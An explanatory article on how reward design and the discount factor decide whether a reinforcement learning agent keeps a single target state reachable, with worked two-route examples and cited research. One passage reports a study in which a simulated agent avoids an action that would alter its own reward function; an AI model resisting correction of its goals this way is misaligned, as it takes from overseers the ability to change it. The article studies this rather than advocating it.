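# Why a reinforcement learning agent rewarded for one target state may keep that state reachable

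## States, rewards, and what it means to keep a target reachable

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program or robot that chooses actions) learns from a numerical reward how to act over many steps. In the simplest case, the designer picks a single target state and rewards the agent only for being there. The agent gets no reward for caution or survival, but it may still have a reason to act cautiously, because some actions make the target permanently unreachable and so end its reward. The strength of this reason depends on exactly how the designer writes the reward and how much value a reward loses when it comes late. If delay reduces that value enough, the best course can be a short route that sometimes leaves the agent permanently unable to reach the target, even though a longer route never does.

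### A map of rooms

The standard mathematical model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). A building with four rooms is a simple example, where each room is a state. The agent starts in the hall. From there it can walk into the gallery, stay where it is, or enter the cellar, which has no exit. A stiff door separates the gallery from the library. Each push on the door has a probability of 1/2 of taking the agent through. If the push fails, the agent stays in the gallery, where it can push again or go back to the hall. The library is the target state, written g.

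The rooms are the states of this process, and the moves open to the agent in each room are its actions. Each state and action has transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state. For example, a push in the gallery leads to the library with probability 0.5 and leaves the agent in the gallery with probability 0.5. The word "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, so the tenth push is as likely to work as the first. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or in some versions to each state and action.

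The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, weights rewards by when they arrive. A reward of 1 received after k steps is worth γᵏ. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field (Murphy, 2025), gives two reasons for setting γ below 1. It keeps the total reward finite when the process runs forever, provided the rewards are bounded, and it makes early rewards worth more than late ones. The preference for earlier rewards is mild when γ is near 1. At γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

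The value function of a policy gives, for each starting state, the average discounted total that the agent collects by following it:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from s.

An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this measure. Values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the reward there plus γ times the average value of the next state. Suppose the agent in the building gets 1 point, once, on entering the library, and that γ = 0.9. Let v be the value of standing in the gallery for an agent that pushes until the door opens. Each push takes one step and has a 0.5 chance of earning the point; otherwise the agent is back in the gallery. So v = 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × v), which makes v about 0.82. The hall is one step further away and is worth 0.9 × 0.82, about 0.74. Staying in the hall forever is worth 0, and so is the cellar. The optimal policy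 is therefore to walk to the gallery and push.

### Reaching the target, late or never

A state is reachable if some policy has a nonzero chance of getting there, even if that chance is one in a million. A finer measure is a policy's reach probability, the probability that an agent following it ever arrives at the target state. An agent that walks to the gallery and keeps pushing has a reach probability of 1, although no fixed number of pushes guarantees success. An agent that tosses a coin in the hall to choose between the gallery and the cellar has a reach probability of 0.5.

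The arrival time τ is the number of steps until the agent first reaches the target, and it is infinite if the agent never does. For the agent that keeps pushing, τ is 2 with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, and so on, with an average of 3. For the coin-tossing agent, τ is infinite half of the time, so its average is infinite however quickly the agent reaches the target in the other runs.

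A dead end is a state from which no policy can reach the target. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, express this as a state where the highest probability of reaching the target under any policy is 0. The cellar is a dead end, but the hall is not, even for an agent whose policy is to stay there forever, because another policy could reach the target from it. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) has separate terms for a dead end under one policy and a dead end under every policy. Here, "dead end" means only the second.

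An absorbing state is one that the agent cannot leave. The cellar is both absorbing and a dead end, but a dead end need not be absorbing. If the cellar had a second chamber, the agent could walk back and forth between the two chambers, so both would be dead ends but neither would be absorbing. The target may itself be absorbing, for instance when the task ends on arrival, or it may be a state where the agent can either stay or leave.

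Many environments have no dead ends. *General agents contain world models* (2025) includes a proof that in a finite "communicating" environment, one where every state is reachable from every other, some policy eventually gets from any state to any other with probability 1. The building becomes an environment of this kind if its cellar door is bricked up. A bad move there only wastes time, because the target always stays reachable. Much of classical planning theory makes a similar assumption, that at least one policy reaches the goal from every state with certainty. Kolobov and colleagues object that this leaves out catastrophic failures, which matter for a rover on Mars or a robot in a building with staircases. Planners call a policy that is certain to reach the goal "proper", but ICLR Blogposts' *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals* uses the word for any policy with some chance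 of being at the goal at some finite time, which is a far weaker condition.

### Goal-preserving and goal-losing actions

Some mistakes only delay the agent, while others make the target unreachable. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) draws this distinction for programs that delegate work to an AI agent with access to resources such as files and databases. A wrong answer from the agent usually requires only one more query, but a wrong action can change the environment irreversibly. Suppose some finite sequence of actions leads from a state to the goal. An action in that state is goal-preserving if the goal is still reachable afterwards, and goal-losing if it is not. Walking between the hall and the gallery is goal-preserving, but going through the cellar door is goal-losing.

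A goal-preserving action keeps the target reachable but doesn't necessarily bring the agent closer to it. Waiting in the hall is also goal-preserving, because the agent can still reach the library afterwards, but an agent that waits forever never enters it. Wang points out that the agent may not be able to tell whether an action is goal-preserving before taking it, since the definition depends on what the environment actually allows.

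Wang assumes a deterministic environment, where an action in a given state always has the same result, and leaves random environments for later work. The uncertainty in the paper comes from the AI agent's own choices. In an MDP the environment can also be random, so the same action may preserve the target one time and lose it another. For example, a rotten floorboard in front of the library door might drop the agent into the cellar on 1 push in 100. A push then carries a goal-loss risk of 1%, so it can't be classed as simply goal-preserving or goal-losing.

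Such risks accumulate. Let qₜ be the probability of goal loss at step t, given that there has been none before. Wang's formula for the probability of no goal loss over H steps is a product:

P(no goal loss in H steps) = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_H).

This is the chain rule of probability, so it holds whether the randomness comes from the agent or the environment. With a 1% risk at each of 100 steps, the product is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

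Over an endless run, any constant risk of losing the target makes its loss certain. Wang proves that the chance of never losing it stays above zero only if the risks at each step add up to a finite total and none of them equals 1. Loss can therefore be certain even when the risks shrink. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum is infinite, and the chance of keeping the target reachable for H steps is 1/(H + 1), which tends to zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite, and the target stays reachable forever with probability 1/2.

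An agent heading for a goal needs to survive only until it arrives. Wang considers attempts that succeed with probability p, lose the goal with probability q, and otherwise change nothing, so that the agent can try again. The chance that success comes before loss is p/(p + q). If a push opens the library door with probability 0.5 and breaks the floorboard with probability 0.01, the agent gets into the library with probability 0.5/0.51, about 0.98. If the door were stiffer and opened on only 1 push in 20, with the same risk to the floorboard, that probability would fall to 0.05/0.06, about 0.83. The probability of getting through ten doors in a row would be about 0.82 with the easier doors and 0.16 with the stiffer ones. When every attempt carries some risk, an agent that needs more attempts is more likely to lose the goal before reaching it.

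### Two meanings of "goal preservation"

In AI safety writing, "preserving a goal" often means keeping an agent's own goal unchanged, rather than keeping a target state reachable. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) examines the former, which some authors call goal-content integrity, by simulating an agent that builds petrol and electric cars and can also take an action that alters its reward function. The agent avoids that action when the new reward function would differ materially from the old one.

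An agent's reward function and its ability to reach the target state can change independently. If the agent is shut in the cellar, it has the same reward function but can't reach the library. If its designers instead change the reward function so that it rewards being in the gallery, the library is as reachable as before, but the agent gets no reward for going there. Below, "goal preservation" means keeping the target state reachable.

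### Where rewards for a single state occur

Researchers in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning train a single policy to reach whichever state they specify. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) uses the simplest such reward, 1 if the agent is in the goal state g and 0 otherwise, and then asks how an agent might select g for itself. With such rewards, the value function measures how reachable the goal is over the steps to come, an interpretation that *ViSA* (2026) adopts.

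Planning, an older field, usually starts from goal states and the costs of actions. According to *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a common set-up gives a positive or zero reward for reaching the goal and zero or a small penalty for every other move.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, also use rewards for a single state. The reward functions whose optimal policies they compare include "state indicator" rewards, which are worth 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. They call an action instrumental to an objective when it helps to achieve that objective, and keeping a target reachable is instrumental in this sense. Instrumental convergence is the further thesis that the same means serve a wide range of final goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of this thesis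 are too weak to support the conclusions that others draw from it.

An ICLR Blogposts article shows how to turn any discounted problem into one of reaching a single state, so a reward for one state is more general than it may seem. The construction rescales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and adds two absorbing states, success and failure. At each step, the process continues as before with probability γ and stops with probability 1 − γ. If it stops, it ends in success with probability equal to the current reward, and otherwise in failure. The policy most likely to end in success is then the optimal policy for the original problem. But this success state is only a formal device, and keeping it reachable doesn't show whether the agent keeps any particular room or object within reach.

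### The two-route example

A small decision problem illustrates most of the relevant ideas. The agent starts by choosing between two routes to the target state, and it cannot switch afterward. The gamble route takes 2 steps. On the second step, the agent reaches the target with probability 0.9 and otherwise enters an absorbing dead end. The safe route takes 10 steps and always reaches the target.

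| | Gamble route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the target, if the agent arrives | 2 | 10 |
| Reach probability | 0.9 | 1 |
| Arrival time τ | 2 with probability 0.9, infinite with probability 0.1 | always 10 |

The safe route is called safe because its steps carry no risk, not because it is long. If each of its ten steps carried a 1% risk of losing the goal, its reach probability would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. The agent would then take eight extra steps to improve its chance of reaching the goal by less than half a percentage point.

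Kolobov and colleagues describe a similar problem. Someone with an expensive ticket for a concert in another city remembers it only on the day. A business jet is almost certain to arrive in time but costs a great deal, while a regular airline is cheap but has a layover, with a fair chance of a missed connection. They conclude that a rational traveller takes the regular airline, because missing the concert costs no more than the price of the ticket. In the two-route example, the safe option takes more time instead of more money, and the penalty for the dead end is undefined until someone specifies a reward function.

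## Three ways to write a reward for one target state

Designers commonly write a reward for a single target state in one of three ways. An arrival reward gives the agent 1 only the first time it reaches the target. An occupancy reward gives it 1 for every step it spends there. A step penalty gives it −1 for every step before it arrives and 0 from then on.

All three are in use. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) gives a reward of 1 for entering a set of goal states. Gershman's reward for being in the goal state, which Murphy also uses, amounts to an occupancy reward if the agent can remain there. *DISCOVER* (2025), a method for training agents to reach difficult goals, gives a reward of −1 everywhere outside the goal. If the target is absorbing and γ is below 1, all three rank policies the same way, even though an occupancy reward might seem to favour staying at the target and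 a step cost to favour reaching it quickly.

### Why the three rewards agree

Suppose the agent starts outside the target. An arrival reward is then worth γ^τ, where τ is the arrival time, or 0 if the agent never arrives. Averaged over runs, this gives the policy's value:

arrival reward: V = E[γ^τ].

Under an occupancy reward, the agent collects 1 at step τ and at every later step, because it cannot leave. The total γ^τ + γ^(τ+1) + … is a geometric series with the sum γ^τ/(1 − γ), so

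occupancy reward: V = E[γ^τ]/(1 − γ).

Under a step-cost reward, the agent pays 1 at each of the steps 0 to τ − 1. These costs add up to (1 − γ^τ)/(1 − γ), so

step-cost reward: V = −(1 − E[γ^τ])/(1 − γ).

Under each of the three rewards, a policy's value is a constant plus a positive multiple of E[γ^τ]. A policy with a higher E[γ^τ] therefore has a higher value under all three, so the ranking of policies is the same.

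In the two-route example, E[γ^τ] is 0.9γ² for the gamble route and γ¹⁰ for the safe route. At γ = 0.99 the values are:

| Reward | Gamble route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 0.882 | 0.904 |
| Occupancy | 88.2 | 90.4 |
| Step cost | −11.8 | −9.6 |

The safe route has a higher value than the gamble route under each of the three rewards. With a penalty of 1 per step, the gamble route has a 0.9 probability of a discounted total penalty of 1 + 0.99 = 1.99. It has a 0.1 probability of a penalty on every step forever, for a discounted total of 100. The expected penalty is 0.9 × 1.99 + 0.1 × 100 ≈ 11.79.

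E[γ^τ] combines speed and the chance of success in one number. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* assumes a deterministic environment, where a higher value always means fewer steps to the goal, so a value of 0.904 at γ = 0.99 must correspond to ten steps. In a stochastic environment, different combinations of speed and chance of success can give the same value. The gamble route takes only 2 steps, but its value of 0.882 falls between those of 12-step and 13-step routes that are guaranteed to succeed.

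### The same optimum, but different training

The step-cost reward is the occupancy reward minus 1 on every step. Since every run goes on forever, this lowers every policy's value by the same amount, 1/(1 − γ).

Adding the same constant to every reward does affect learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a case of reward shaping. The designer assigns each state a number, its potential, and adds to each reward γ times the next state's potential minus the current state's potential. If every state has the potential c/(γ − 1), this adds c to every reward. Earlier work had shown that shaping has the same effect on learning as adding the potentials to the agent's initial value estimates. So at γ = 0.99, subtracting 1 from every reward is like starting with estimates that are 100 higher.

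High initial estimates encourage exploration because each action the agent tries turns out worse than its estimate, which makes the untried actions look better. Koenig and Simmons's *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* proves that two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm, become tractable on goal-reaching problems if the designer either penalises every action or changes the initial estimates. The equivalence with shaping helps explain why either change works.

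*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared rewards on a simulated robot arm that had to move its fingertip to a target. One version gave 1 for each step inside the target, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Another gave −1 per step until the fingertip came almost to rest at the target. A third gave 1 inside the target and a penalty for distance outside it. Over 30 runs of each, the agents given −1 per step learned more slowly and less evenly, but their final policies reached the target fastest and stayed in it longest. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns optimal policies rather than the policies that training finds. The versions also differed in when an episode ended and in whether the arm had to stop moving, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards.

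### The price of a dead end

An agent in a dead end receives the step penalty forever, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ). A designer who chooses γ = 0.99 therefore makes losing the target as bad as 100 undiscounted step penalties, perhaps without meaning to. The equivalent is 10 penalties at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Arrival and occupancy rewards imply the same trade-off, since they rank policies the same way.

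With a penalty of 1 per step until arrival, an agent that never arrives has a total discounted penalty of 1/(1 − γ). This is larger than the penalty for any route that is certain to arrive, which is (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) for a route of n steps. But at γ = 0.99, a route certain to arrive in 1,000 steps has a penalty of 99.996, compared with 100 for never arriving, so an agent that far from its target has almost no reason to keep it reachable.

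### What changes without discounting

At γ = 1 the three rewards no longer agree. Under the arrival reward, a route's value is its probability of reaching the target, however long it takes, so the gamble route is worth 0.9 and the safe route 1. In an exercise from Sutton and Barto's textbook, reprinted in *Exercise Solutions*, a robot gets +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, without discounting, and shows no improvement at escaping. One explanation is that a slow escape earns as much reward as a fast one.

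Under the step-cost reward, a policy's value is minus its average arrival time. That is −10 for the safe route and minus infinity for the gamble route, because one run in ten never arrives. A route that failed once in a million runs would also be worth minus infinity, so this reward gives tiny and large risks of never arriving the same value. Under an undiscounted occupancy reward, any policy with some chance of arriving is worth plus infinity, so the two routes tie.

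According to Vasan and colleagues, one advantage of the step cost is that it needs no discounting. This is reasonable if the agent always reaches the goal eventually, but dead ends make some other limit necessary. *DISCOVER* limits the length of an episode, which ends early only when the agent reaches the goal. With an undiscounted cost of 1 per step and a limit of H steps, a failed run has a total cost of H. The gamble route then has an expected cost of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × H, which is higher than the safe route's cost only if H is above 82. The time limit therefore determines how heavily failure is penalized, as the discount factor did before.

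Vasan and colleagues use a time limit differently. When the arm runs out of time, they move it to a new starting position, keep the same target, and add a penalty for the time the reset takes. In their example, an agent times out three times at 100 steps, loses 20 for each reset, and then reaches the target in 25 steps, for a total reward of −385. Since the episode continues until the arm succeeds, the agent can't avoid further penalties by running out of time.

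### When failure ends the episode

In many simulations, a run stops when the robot falls over or crashes, and the step cost stops with it. Suppose the two-route example works this way, without discounting. The gamble route has a return of −2 whether it succeeds or fails, and the safe route has a return of −10, so the agent would choose the gamble route even if it always failed. If a dead end were one step away, the optimal policy would be to enter it immediately, for a return of −1. Discounting hardly changes the comparison between the two routes, whose returns are −1.99 and −9.56 at γ = 0.99.

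The other two rewards don't have this problem, because a dead end earns the agent 0 whether or not the run continues. But if the run also ends on arrival, the agent collects an occupancy reward only once, which makes it an arrival reward.

The proof of agreement assumed that every run is endless, so subtracting 1 from the reward at each step takes the same amount from every run. When runs can end, a shorter run loses less. Müller and Kudenko point out that adding the same constant to all rewards can therefore change the optimal policy in tasks with terminal states, where a run ends. With the same negative reward at every step, an agent may learn to head for any terminal state it has already found.

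Ending a run is mathematically the same as moving the agent to an absorbing state with a reward of 0 forever. This 0 is better than anything the agent can get by continuing if all other rewards are negative, and worse if they are all positive. Programmers still usually treat it as "no information", according to *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023).

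*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examines both cases in imitation learning, where a program infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. In one example with γ = 0.99, the expert passes through two states to reach the goal. The inferred reward is about 0.3 for the first move, 0.48 for the last and close to 0 for stepping back. The direct path has a discounted return of about 0.77, while a path that steps back once and repeats the first move has a return of about 1.06. The agent can therefore earn more by postponing the goal, even though each of the expert's moves earns a positive reward.

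*DERAIL* (2020) includes two small tasks that expose these biases. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well in the negative task and badly in the positive one, so a designer who ran only the negative task could mistake the bias for skill.

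### Choosing a value for terminal states

A designer can also give terminal states a value other than 0. Suppose every step earns r, the run ends after L steps, and the terminal state is worth V_T. The total is

r/(1 − γ) + γᴸ × (V_T − r/(1 − γ)).

The length of the run affects only γᴸ, which shrinks as L grows. If V_T is above r/(1 − γ), shorter runs are better, and if it is below, longer runs are better. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) derives this threshold for deterministic environments. When r is negative, its theorem as printed gives the same ranking on both sides of the threshold, but the formula shows that the ranking still reverses.

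For a step cost of 1 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is −100, the discounted return from never finishing. A terminal state worth 0 is above this threshold, so the agent does best by finishing as soon as possible. If the terminal state is worth exactly −100, the length of the run doesn't affect the return. If it is worth −101, the agent gets a higher return by never finishing.

This threshold applies when all terminal states have the same value, but the target and the dead end should have different values. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes a similar difficulty in imitation learning, where an agent may fail to distinguish success from failure when a task can end in several ways and only some count as success. In the two-route example, giving the target a value of 0 and the dead end a value of −100 solves the problem. At γ =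 0.99, the gamble route is then worth −1.99 − 0.1 × 0.99² × 100 = −11.79, the same as when the agent kept receiving −1 per step after failure.

Kostrikov and colleagues get the correct total by having their algorithm learn a reward for the absorbing state, so the end of a run is no longer worth 0 by default. A designer who knows which endings are failures can instead set their value by hand and can choose a penalty other than 1/(1 − γ).

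### Rewards on other states

If other states also carry rewards, the target's reward has to be large enough to compete with them. An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Reward Bound for Behavioral Guarantee of Model-Based Planning Agents*, note that designers often just pick a big number such as 9999, which fails if another state has a similarly large one. They propose a bound instead. Let R be the reward for reaching the target, and let J be the number of steps within which the agent should get there. For every path that avoids the target, the bound requires

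γᴶ × R > the discounted total of the rewards along that path.

The bound assumes a deterministic environment, an accurate model of it and rewards that are never negative. For example, take γ = 0.99 and J = 10, and suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in a lounge next to the starting room. The target is ten steps away, and the run ends when the agent reaches it. For a planner that looks ten steps ahead, going to the lounge and staying there is worth 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.47. The bound therefore requires 0.99¹⁰ × R > 9.47, so R must be above about 10.5.

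That may not be enough, because An and colleagues' agent carries out only the first action of its plan and then plans again. Suppose R is 11 and the agent is now in the lounge, next door to the target. Entering immediately is worth 0.99 × 11, about 10.9. Staying for nine more steps and entering on the tenth is worth about 18.5, so the agent stays. It faces the same choice at every later step and stays each time, so it never enters the target, even though every plan it makes ends there.

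Entering now is better than waiting one more step only if R is greater than 1 + 0.99R, so R must be greater than 100. In general, R must be greater than r/(1 − γ), where r is the reward per step in the lounge. If the agent starts ten steps from the target and counts rewards over an endless future, R must be slightly higher, about 109.5, because the target's reward comes later.

An occupancy reward can be much smaller. If the target gives R on every step, R = 1.1 is enough to draw the agent out of the lounge from ten steps away. The three rewards can therefore lead to different behavior once other states also have rewards. Suppose the target's reward is 1 and the lounge's is 0.5 per step. Under an arrival reward, staying in the lounge forever is worth 49.5 and going to the target only 0.904, so the agent stays. Under an occupancy reward, going to the target is worth 90.4, so the agent leaves.

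A reward can keep an agent from finishing even if it is smaller than the penalty the agent takes to earn it. Yin and colleagues give an example in which an agent can end a run in two moves, each with a penalty of 1. After the first move, it can instead step back to the start and earn a reward equal to the discount factor, γ. Going back and forth forever has a discounted value of −1, while finishing is worth −1 − γ, so the agent never finishes. Without discounting, its losses would grow without limit. Yin and colleagues stress that this happens however close γ is to 1, but their example sets the reward for stepping back equal to γ. If that reward were fixed at 0.99, an agent with γ = 0.999 would finish.

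A reward in the dead end has a particularly strong effect. An and colleagues' bound doesn't cover the two-route example, because the outcome of the gamble route is random, but we can calculate the values directly. Suppose the agent gets a reward of R for arriving at the target and c per step in the dead end, with γ = 0.99. The gamble route is worth 0.882R + 9.8c and the safe route 0.904R, so the agent prefers the safe route only if R is more than about 440 times c. With R = 1, a reward of 0.003 per step in the dead end makes it gamble.

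## How the discount factor decides between the short gamble and the safe route

When only the target carries a reward, the arrival, occupancy and step-cost rewards all rank policies by E[γ^τ], so the choice between the two routes depends only on the discount factor. The safe route is better at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.95 the gamble is worth 0.812 and the safe route only 0.599. The optimal policy then takes the gamble, which reaches the target eight steps sooner when it succeeds but has a 10% chance of never reaching it.

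### The threshold

Suppose a short route takes k steps and reaches the target with probability p, while a longer one takes n steps and reaches it with a higher probability q. Failure on either route leads to a dead end. Under an arrival reward the routes are worth pγᵏ and qγⁿ, so the short route is better exactly when

pγᵏ > qγⁿ.

Dividing both sides by qγᵏ gives p/q > γⁿ⁻ᵏ. The short route is therefore better when γ is below the threshold

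γ* = (p/q)^(1/(n − k)),

and the long route is better when γ is above it. In the two-route example, p/q is 0.9 and n − k is 8, so γ* = 0.9^(1/8), or about 0.987.

| Discount factor | Gamble route | Safe route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.349 | Gamble |
| 0.95 | 0.812 | 0.599 | Gamble |
| 0.987 (γ*) | 0.877 | 0.877 | Equal |
| 0.99 | 0.882 | 0.904 | Safe |
| 0.999 | 0.898 | 0.990 | Safe |

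The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two routes' success probabilities and the difference in their lengths. If both routes began with the same 100-step corridor, both values would be multiplied by γ¹⁰⁰ and the threshold would still be 0.987. The threshold rises when the gamble becomes less risky or the safe route becomes longer, as the next table shows for a safe route that is certain to succeed.

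| Chance that the gamble succeeds | γ* if it saves 1 step | γ* if it saves 8 steps | γ* if it saves 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.917 | 0.9931 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.987 | 0.9989 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9987 | 0.9999 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.99987 | 0.99999 |

By the same inequality, a gamble that saves d steps over a route certain to succeed is worth taking if its failure probability is at most 1 − γᵈ. For eight steps, this limit is 34% at γ = 0.95, 7.7% at γ = 0.99 and 0.8% at γ = 0.999. When the limit is small, it is roughly 1 − γ for each step saved.

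No discount factor below 1 rules out gambling. Even at γ = 0.999, a gamble with a 63% chance of a dead end is better than a certain route that takes 1,000 more steps. But for any given pair of routes, the more reliable one is better once γ is close enough to 1, because E[γ^τ] then approaches the probability of reaching the target, as *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proves. The formula assumes that the target gives its reward only once or that the agent never leaves it. If the target gives reward repeatedly and the agent can lose it again, a higher γ can favour the gamble.

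A designer who doesn't know the routes in advance can't calculate γ*, but may know the maximum episode length, H. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, train agents on goals such as reaching a target without a collision, and limit the bias towards early success by requiring γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H). Every success within H steps is then worth at least 1 − ξ, so a policy whose chance of success is higher by more than ξ always has the higher value. With H = 10 and ξ = 0.1, the bound is 0.9895, slightly above γ* in the two-route example because it would also rule out a gamble that took no time.

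### Discounting as a random deadline

Suppose the process stops permanently with probability 1 − γ at each step, as in the ICLR Blogposts construction. It then lasts τ steps with probability γ^τ, so the value of a policy under an arrival reward, E[γ^τ], is also the probability that the agent reaches the target before the process stops.

Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, work this out for an agent that must reach a target set before it enters a "cemetery" set, as an aircraft must reach its destination without colliding. They introduce a random time that is independent of the agent's behaviour and equals n with probability (1 − γ)γⁿ, so the probability that it is t or later is γᵗ. The discounted value is therefore the probability that the agent reaches the target by the random time and before it enters the cemetery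 set. They write the first condition as a strict inequality, but arriving exactly at the random time counts too.

A discounting agent therefore maximizes a reach probability, but one with a deadline. In the two-route example, the deadline and the dead end are the only causes of failure:

| | Arrives in time | Runs out of time | Enters the dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble route, γ = 0.95 | 0.812 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
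| Safe route, γ = 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.401 | 0 |
| Gamble route, γ = 0.99 | 0.882 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| Safe route, γ = 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.096 | 0 |

At γ = 0.95, an agent taking the safe route avoids the dead end but runs out of time in 40% of runs. As Chatterjee and colleagues point out, the discounted value depends on how early successful runs reach the target, not on when the others fail, so an agent gains nothing by entering a dead end later rather than sooner.

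An agent that knew it had exactly ten steps would take the safe route, which would then be certain to succeed. With nine steps, it would have to gamble. This random deadline has no such cutoff, because the chance of stopping at the next step is the same after 50 steps as after none.

*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also interprets γ as the probability that an episode continues, but its method assigns a stopped episode a value based on the state where the agent stopped. An arrival reward gives 0 to every episode that stops before the target, even if the agent is one step away.

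If the agent faces a constant risk of interruption, γ can represent that risk, and the gamble may be the best way to reach the target. But designers often choose γ for other reasons. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) notes that a γ close to 1 makes training updates more variable, which can make learning slow and unstable. If a designer lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.95 to avoid this, the optimal policy in the two-route example changes from the safe route to the gamble. One run in ten then ends in the dead end, although nothing would have interrupted the agent on the safe route.

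The length of a time step has a similar effect. Murphy gives a rule of thumb that an agent with γ = 1 − 1/T expects to last about T steps, so with steps of 0.1 seconds, γ = 0.95 corresponds to two seconds. Suppose a programmer divides each one-second step in the two-route example into ten. The gamble route now takes 20 steps and the safe route 100. If γ stays at 0.99, the gamble route is worth 0.736 and the safe route 0.366, so the agent now gambles where it previously took the safe route. To keep the original choice, the programmer has to raise γ to 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.999.

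### When the agent can try again

At γ = 0.99, the safe route is better only because a failed gamble is permanent. Suppose failure instead returns the agent to the start, where it can gamble again. Let W be the value of continuing to gamble until it succeeds. After k steps, the agent is either at the target or back at the start, so

W = γᵏ × (p + (1 − p)W), which gives W = pγᵏ / (1 − (1 − p)γᵏ).

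With p = 0.9, k = 2 and γ = 0.99, W is 0.978, well above the safe route's 0.904. Each attempt still has a 10% chance of failing, but the agent now reaches the target with probability 1, after an average of 2.2 steps.

The gamble has to be much more reliable when failure is irreversible. At γ = 0.99, a two-step gamble that may end in a dead end is better than the safe route only if it succeeds more than 92% of the time. If the agent can try again, a success rate of just over 19% is enough.

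If a failed attempt returns the agent to the start with probability r and otherwise leads to a dead end, the gamble's value is pγᵏ / (1 − (1 − p)rγᵏ). At γ = 0.99, the gamble is better than the safe route once r is above about 0.25, so it can be the better choice even when most failures are permanent.

When every policy reaches the target eventually, the choice depends entirely on arrival times, and different measures of speed can rank the policies differently. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) gives an example with two actions. One succeeds with the same probability q on every attempt. The other succeeds with probability 1/2 on the first attempt and p on each later one. With q = 0.35 and p = 0.3, the second action has the shorter average arrival time, 2.67 steps against 2.86, and the higher discounted value at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99. But for any deadline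 of five steps or more, the first action is more likely to reach the target in time, because its later attempts have a higher chance of success. An agent that maximizes discounted reward therefore doesn't necessarily have the best chance of meeting a long fixed deadline.

### Uncertain arrival times

The gamble can be worth the risk even if failure doesn't return the agent to the start. Suppose failure puts the agent on a detour that eventually reaches the target. At γ = 0.99, the gamble route is still better than the safe route if the detour takes 147 steps. The gambling agent would then need 16.7 steps on average, compared with ten for the safe route, with no risk of a dead end on either route.

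This happens because γ^τ is a convex function of τ: it falls steeply at first and then flattens out. At γ = 0.9, arriving at step 1 instead of step 10 raises the value by 0.551, from 0.349 to 0.9, while arriving at step 19 lowers it by only 0.214, to 0.135. An even chance of arriving at step 1 or step 19 is therefore worth 0.518, compared with 0.349 for a certain arrival at step 10, even though the average arrival time is the same. The gamble is worth as much as a certain arrival in about 6.3 steps.

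If the gamble leads to a dead end, the agent never reaches the target, so its arrival time τ is infinite and γ^τ is 0. The gamble can still be optimal, even though this possibility makes its average arrival time infinite.

Economists call a fixed prize paid on a random date a time lottery. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driver choosing between routes with different risks of heavy traffic. Someone who maximizes expected discounted utility always prefers a time lottery to a guaranteed payment of the same prize on the lottery's average date. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) proves the same result under the random-deadline reading of γ, in which a reward has a constant chance of disappearing at each moment.

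People usually don't choose this way. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience*, found in an experiment with real payments that almost all subjects sometimes preferred the certain date. According to Mu and colleagues, only 2.9% of subjects in one version took the uncertain date in all five choices, 12.4% took the certain date every time, and the rest chose each at least once.

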